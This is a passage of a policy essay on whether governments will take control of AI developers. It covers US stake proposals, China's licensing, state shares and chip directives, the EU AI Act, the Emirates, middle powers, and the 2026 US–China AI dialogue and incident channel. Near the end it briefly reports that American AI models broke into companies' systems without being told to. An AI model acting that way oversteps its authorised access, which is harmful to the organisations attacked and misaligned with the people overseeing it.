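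Public ownership can also separate income from control. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, a column named after the Tennessee Valley Authority, the New Deal's public power company, business professor Kim Sung-jae describes proposals for two kinds of shares. Nonvoting shares would give citizens income but no say in decisions, while golden shares would produce no income but let the government veto decisions that threaten public safety. Most of the politicians were asking for the income, though someone worried about dangerous models would want the golden share.

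Most of the people who argued from national security did not ask for government ownership. The commission of 2024 wanted contracts with the companies, Hegseth wanted Claude without its limits, and Lutnick wanted foreigners cut off from two models for a while. Private companies could do all of this without being owned by the government. The early writers were right that security concerns would move officials to act, but they probably overestimated how much officials would need to own.

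Governments with different motives would also step in at different times. In Aschenbrenner's account, the government steps in when AI is at its most powerful and a rival is close behind. A government that wants a share of the profits has most to gain when the companies are rich, and a rescue happens only after a crash. If the US government nationalised OpenAI in 2028 because the company had run out of money, the prediction of government control would be literally true, but for reasons that had very little to do with the theory behind it.

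Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said in June that he had been telling fellow technology bosses for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". Lichtenberg's account suggests he was thinking mainly of public anger over jobs, and he urged companies to stop boasting that AI had let them fire people. Karp gave no date or odds, and numerical forecasts are scarce. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), an online discussion of the commission's proposal, includes a reader's link to a question about a Manhattan-style project on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. Few people had traded on it, so its price would have been weak evidence of the real chances.

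A better market would need to define nationalisation carefully. Trump accepting OpenAI's 5% would be enough for a "yes" if any federal shareholding in a frontier developer counted. If the definition required majority ownership, the question would resolve as "no" even if Congress passed Sanders's bill, which calls for a half stake.

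## Whether the prediction holds outside the United States

The United States is an unusual place to test a prediction about governments in general. Most of the leading developers are American, and American courts can stop a president, as Judge Lin did when she blocked parts of the campaign against Anthropic. Chinese courts rarely obstruct the leadership on anything it considers important, so the Chinese government would face few legal obstacles if it wanted to run its AI companies. The European Union and most other states face a different obstacle, because the companies they might want to control are mostly foreign.

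### How the Chinese state influences developers

Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard requires the company to have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, starting with threats to "core socialist values". The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

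This is the kind of licensing system that Trump's June 2026 order ruled out. A Chinese developer has to wait for officials to approve a chatbot before launching it at home, and they can refuse. But the rules exempt research and any model that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they give officials little say over what a company trains. The rules also mostly concern what citizens might read. Chinese leaders do regard political stability as a security matter, but the forecasters of the 2010s had a different one in mind.

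Chinese state entities have since bought 1% "special management shares" of the kind Hogarth mentioned in 2018. In 2021 they bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. A fund linked to the internet regulator took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023. Both parent companies now build leading AI models, although the shares are in their media businesses. The US government's much larger stake in Intel did not come with a board seat. Chinese local governments also invest in AI developers. In March 2025 state funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into Zhipu, a Beijing developer that grew out of Tsinghua University.

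Chinese officials also try to stop people and companies from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that they had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus had Chinese founders but had moved its headquarters to Singapore. China's Commerce Ministry reviewed the sale, and the Financial Times reported that two of the founders could not leave China during the review. In April 2026 the state planning agency prohibited the sale. The US government has blocked many Chinese purchases of American companies, but it has not stopped the founders of an American AI company from travelling.

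Chinese officials' instructions on chips intrude further on developers' own decisions. In 2025 officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 and told some of the largest to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Reuters reported that November that officials had barred foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any already installed. According to the Financial Times, officials had also encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on them, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips for training.

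The Chinese government's own computing projects have a mixed record. In 2022 Beijing approved a national network of eight computing hubs, many of them in western provinces with cheap power, and cities now give start-ups vouchers for computing time. But many of the new data centres had the wrong chips or were too far from their customers. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that as much as 80% of the newly built capacity was unused.

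### Whether Beijing directs its developers

Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) was an early argument against the idea that China's AI effort follows a single central plan. Ding, then at Oxford, read the Chinese-language policy documents and found that ministries, local governments, universities and companies were all using the 2017 national strategy to pursue their own interests. He also tried to measure China's and America's capabilities in chips, data, research and commercial AI, and gave China 17 points out of 100 and America 33.

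In later work Ding continued to doubt that China would overtake the United States. In a 2023 Foreign Affairs article, Ding, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao wrote that Chinese language models lagged well behind and depended heavily on American research, so regulating American companies would not give China the lead. DeepSeek's R1 made that gap look smaller than they had suggested. If anything, R1 supported Ding's point about central direction, because DeepSeek began as a side project of a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he was pursuing AGI at a time when official plans hardly mentioned it. Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, argues that countries gain most from technologies like electricity by spreading them through the whole economy, and that China is much better at inventing things than at spreading them. On that view, Beijing would gain little by seizing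 the best laboratory.

China has had state AI projects, but private ones overtook them. In 2021 the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, then one of the largest models in the world. Several people who worked on it later founded or joined private companies, including Zhipu and Moonshot AI. State-owned China Telecom trains large models on Chinese chips, but the models that worry American officials come from private firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Many of these firms publish their models' weights, which the government would probably not allow if it regarded them as military secrets.

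In *AI 2027*, China's leader starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. In January 2026, the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares to the public in Hong Kong. If the government had been planning to merge its developers into one collective, it would have had little reason to let them take on thousands of new shareholders first.

Beijing may not need to nationalise AI companies to control them. Chinese law obliges organisations to assist the intelligence services, large private firms have Communist Party committees, and executives remember what happened to Jack Ma when regulators stopped Ant Group's share sale. A company can have its own aims and still drop them if officials ask. It is therefore hard to tell from outside whether private developers are independent or just doing what the leadership is happy to allow. The chip orders are the most informative evidence because officials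 and companies wanted different things. Officials got their way on what companies bought for state-funded data centres, but when DeepSeek could not train on Huawei's chips, its need for a working model took priority. The claim that governments would intervene is plainly true of China. The claim about control is true of domestic chatbots and the sale of companies to foreigners, but there is little sign yet that officials decide what the leading developers train.

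### The European Union

The EU has strong legal powers over AI models, but they come from product regulation. Under the EU's treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act of 2024 excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under the act, a company may sell a general-purpose model across the single market if the model meets the rules, much as it may sell a car or a medical device under other European laws.

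A developer has extra duties if its model poses "systemic risk". The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The code of practice that explains these duties lists four risks in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. Most of these could appear in an American security memorandum. So the EU regulates security dangers without a security policy for AI, and it does so through product regulators in Brussels rather than an intelligence agency.

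Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Trump administration had to stretch an export law when it wanted Fable 5 off the market in June, whereas the Commission has an explicit power and a procedure for using it, which is closer to what Anthropic had asked for.

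The EU's power to take a model off sale is limited in practice because it stops at the EU's borders. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, taking it off sale in France will not protect French hospitals from a criminal using it in Brazil. Developers can also choose to withhold their models from the EU, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. Regulators will also hesitate to ban a foreign product that domestic companies depend on.

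European leaders increasingly want to depend less on American suppliers. The June order gave them another reason, because it cut off European customers and their governments had no part in the decision. The EU had already decided to open its supercomputers to AI start-ups, and in February 2025 the Commission announced €20 billion for four "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That is about 3% of what the four biggest American spenders planned to invest in 2026 alone. JUPITER, the fastest European supercomputer, opened in Germany in September 2025 with about 24,000 of Nvidia's chips. Even data centres that Europe owns may still need a licence from Washington for new processors.

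National governments make security policy, and France's has gone furthest. Its defence ministry announced in January 2026 that the armed forces would use models from Mistral, a Paris developer in which the French state investment bank holds shares. France is backing a national company and buying from it, two of the milder measures on Hogarth's list, but it has not tried to run the company.

### Influence through capital and energy

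The United Arab Emirates comes closer than most countries to treating AI as decisive for its power. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and the national security adviser, chairs both G42, the country's main AI company, and MGX, an investment firm that put money into Stargate. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi also trained Falcon 180B, which was among the strongest models with public weights when the institute published it in September 2023. For a few months, therefore, a state owned a laboratory not far behind the frontier. The institute had rented the computing power from Amazon, and it soon fell behind companies that could spend far more.

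The Emirates has since relied mainly on electricity and patient investors, which American developers lack. MGX has bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the two governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi for data centres using up to five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. OpenAI and its partners were to take the first gigawatt.

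These investments gave the Emirates access but very little control. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 had to remove Chinese equipment and accept security conditions that both governments backed. American companies were to run much of the campus, and the US government approves the chip sales. In November 2025, six months after the announcement, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. MGX's stakes are small. The Emirates can help a developer it favors, but it cannot decide what the developer trains.

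Business dealings with the president's family may also have helped the United Arab Emirates in Washington. Two weeks before the campus announcement, a co-founder of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, said that the Emirati state-backed investment firm MGX would use the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The White House denied any conflict of interest. Nobody has shown that the currency deal affected the chip decision, but a state that wants to influence American AI policy has obvious reasons to benefit people close to the president.

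Hosting data centres also exposes a country to attack. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that states might attack data centres to stop a rival from building superintelligence, but these were ordinary cloud facilities.

### What middle powers can do

Most countries have no frontier AI developer, no large gas reserves and no sovereign wealth fund available to invest. The question of whether governments or companies are in charge is somewhat different for them, because both the companies and the government that can shut them down are foreign.

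Governments outside the United States can try to build their own models. In August 2025 South Korea picked five teams to compete for public money and chips to build models that were not based on foreign ones. In January 2026 the government dropped the team led by Naver, the country's largest search company, because part of its model came from Alibaba's Qwen. The United Arab Emirates had openly built a model on Qwen in 2025. Starting from a published Chinese model is cheap, and nobody can revoke weights that a country has already downloaded. But the next version may not be free, and a security ministry may worry about what a foreign developer has trained the model to do.

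A few middle powers control something that the great powers need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. In principle this gives the government a veto over much of the industry, but the machines contain American parts, and the Dutch restrictions followed heavy American pressure.

The Netherlands also provides one of the clearest recent cases of a government taking command of a technology company, although the company, Nexperia, makes simple chips, mostly for cars. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law for the first time, because he feared that Nexperia's Chinese owner was moving the company's technology and production out of Europe. The order left ownership unchanged but let him block or reverse the company's major decisions. China responded by stopping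 exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, car makers began to run short of chips, and on 19 November the minister suspended his order. The episode fits the prediction that governments will seek control in an emergency, but it also suggests why a middle power under this kind of pressure might give up sooner than Washington would.

Middle powers might do better by acting together, since a developer would find it harder to abandon a market of several rich countries than a single country. They could also ask for guaranteed access in return for land, electricity or chip-making equipment, and some can offer expertise, as Britain does by testing models before their release. All of these options depend on the goodwill of foreign companies and the US government, and Lutnick's letter in June did not exempt allies.

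### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments with the most influence over AI, have begun to negotiate about it. Their officials first held formal talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed. In May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

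The United States and China disagreed from the start about who needed their dialogue on AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators claimed that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, that July. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, also lead the dialogue on AI.

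After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two texts, which match almost word for word except in their name for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use that term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and the Chinese text still used "AI".

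| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next session by November | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", next session in November |
| Incidents (September) | A channel between the two governments for SI incidents | A channel between the two governments for AI incidents |
| New limits (September) | Trump wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and said China did too | Xi called for AI to remain under human control |
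| Military use (November) | Both leaders agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions | Xi called for guarding against safety risks and keeping AI under human control |
| American chip rules (November) | The limits stay | The foreign and commerce ministries oppose them |

Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump's remark about leaving things as they are, which he made about the technology before the summit began. Xi was more willing to talk about limits, at least in public. People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate. Xi risks little by saying this, since a slower race would suit China, which is behind.

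Bessent was more specific about American aims on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and to avoid misunderstandings between their systems. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department restricted China's access to rented chips. Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written that rule, according to a Bloomberg report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent was therefore helping to deny China computing power while he was responsible for building trust with it on AI.

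Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for human control of AI in general and does not mention armies. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance.

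Even as Bessent described it, the promise requires very little. A person already decides whether an army launches a major operation, and the wording would still let weapons choose their own targets after that. The promise would not have settled the dispute between Hegseth and Anthropic. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered less but was firmer because both governments put it in writing.

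Several early writers thought states might have to negotiate about advanced AI. Bostrom discussed international collaboration as an alternative to a race, Dafoe asked in his agenda how states could make and verify agreements, and Allen and Chan wanted officials to study which uses to restrict by treaty. Trump and Xi began such negotiations in 2026, but neither side has agreed to limit what its developers build or to let the other inspect anything. Trump could not easily promise more, since his arrangements with American developers are voluntary. He told an audience in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, although Fox News reported the same day that he and Xi both wanted regulations.

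The incident channel may prove the most useful result. American models broke into companies' systems during the summer without being told to. If one broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack, and would need some reason to believe the American explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. The hotline did not limit any weapons, but within two months the two governments signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. They had already been negotiating over tests for years, whereas the American and Chinese teams had held one session by the time their presidents met in Shenzhen. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the next session.
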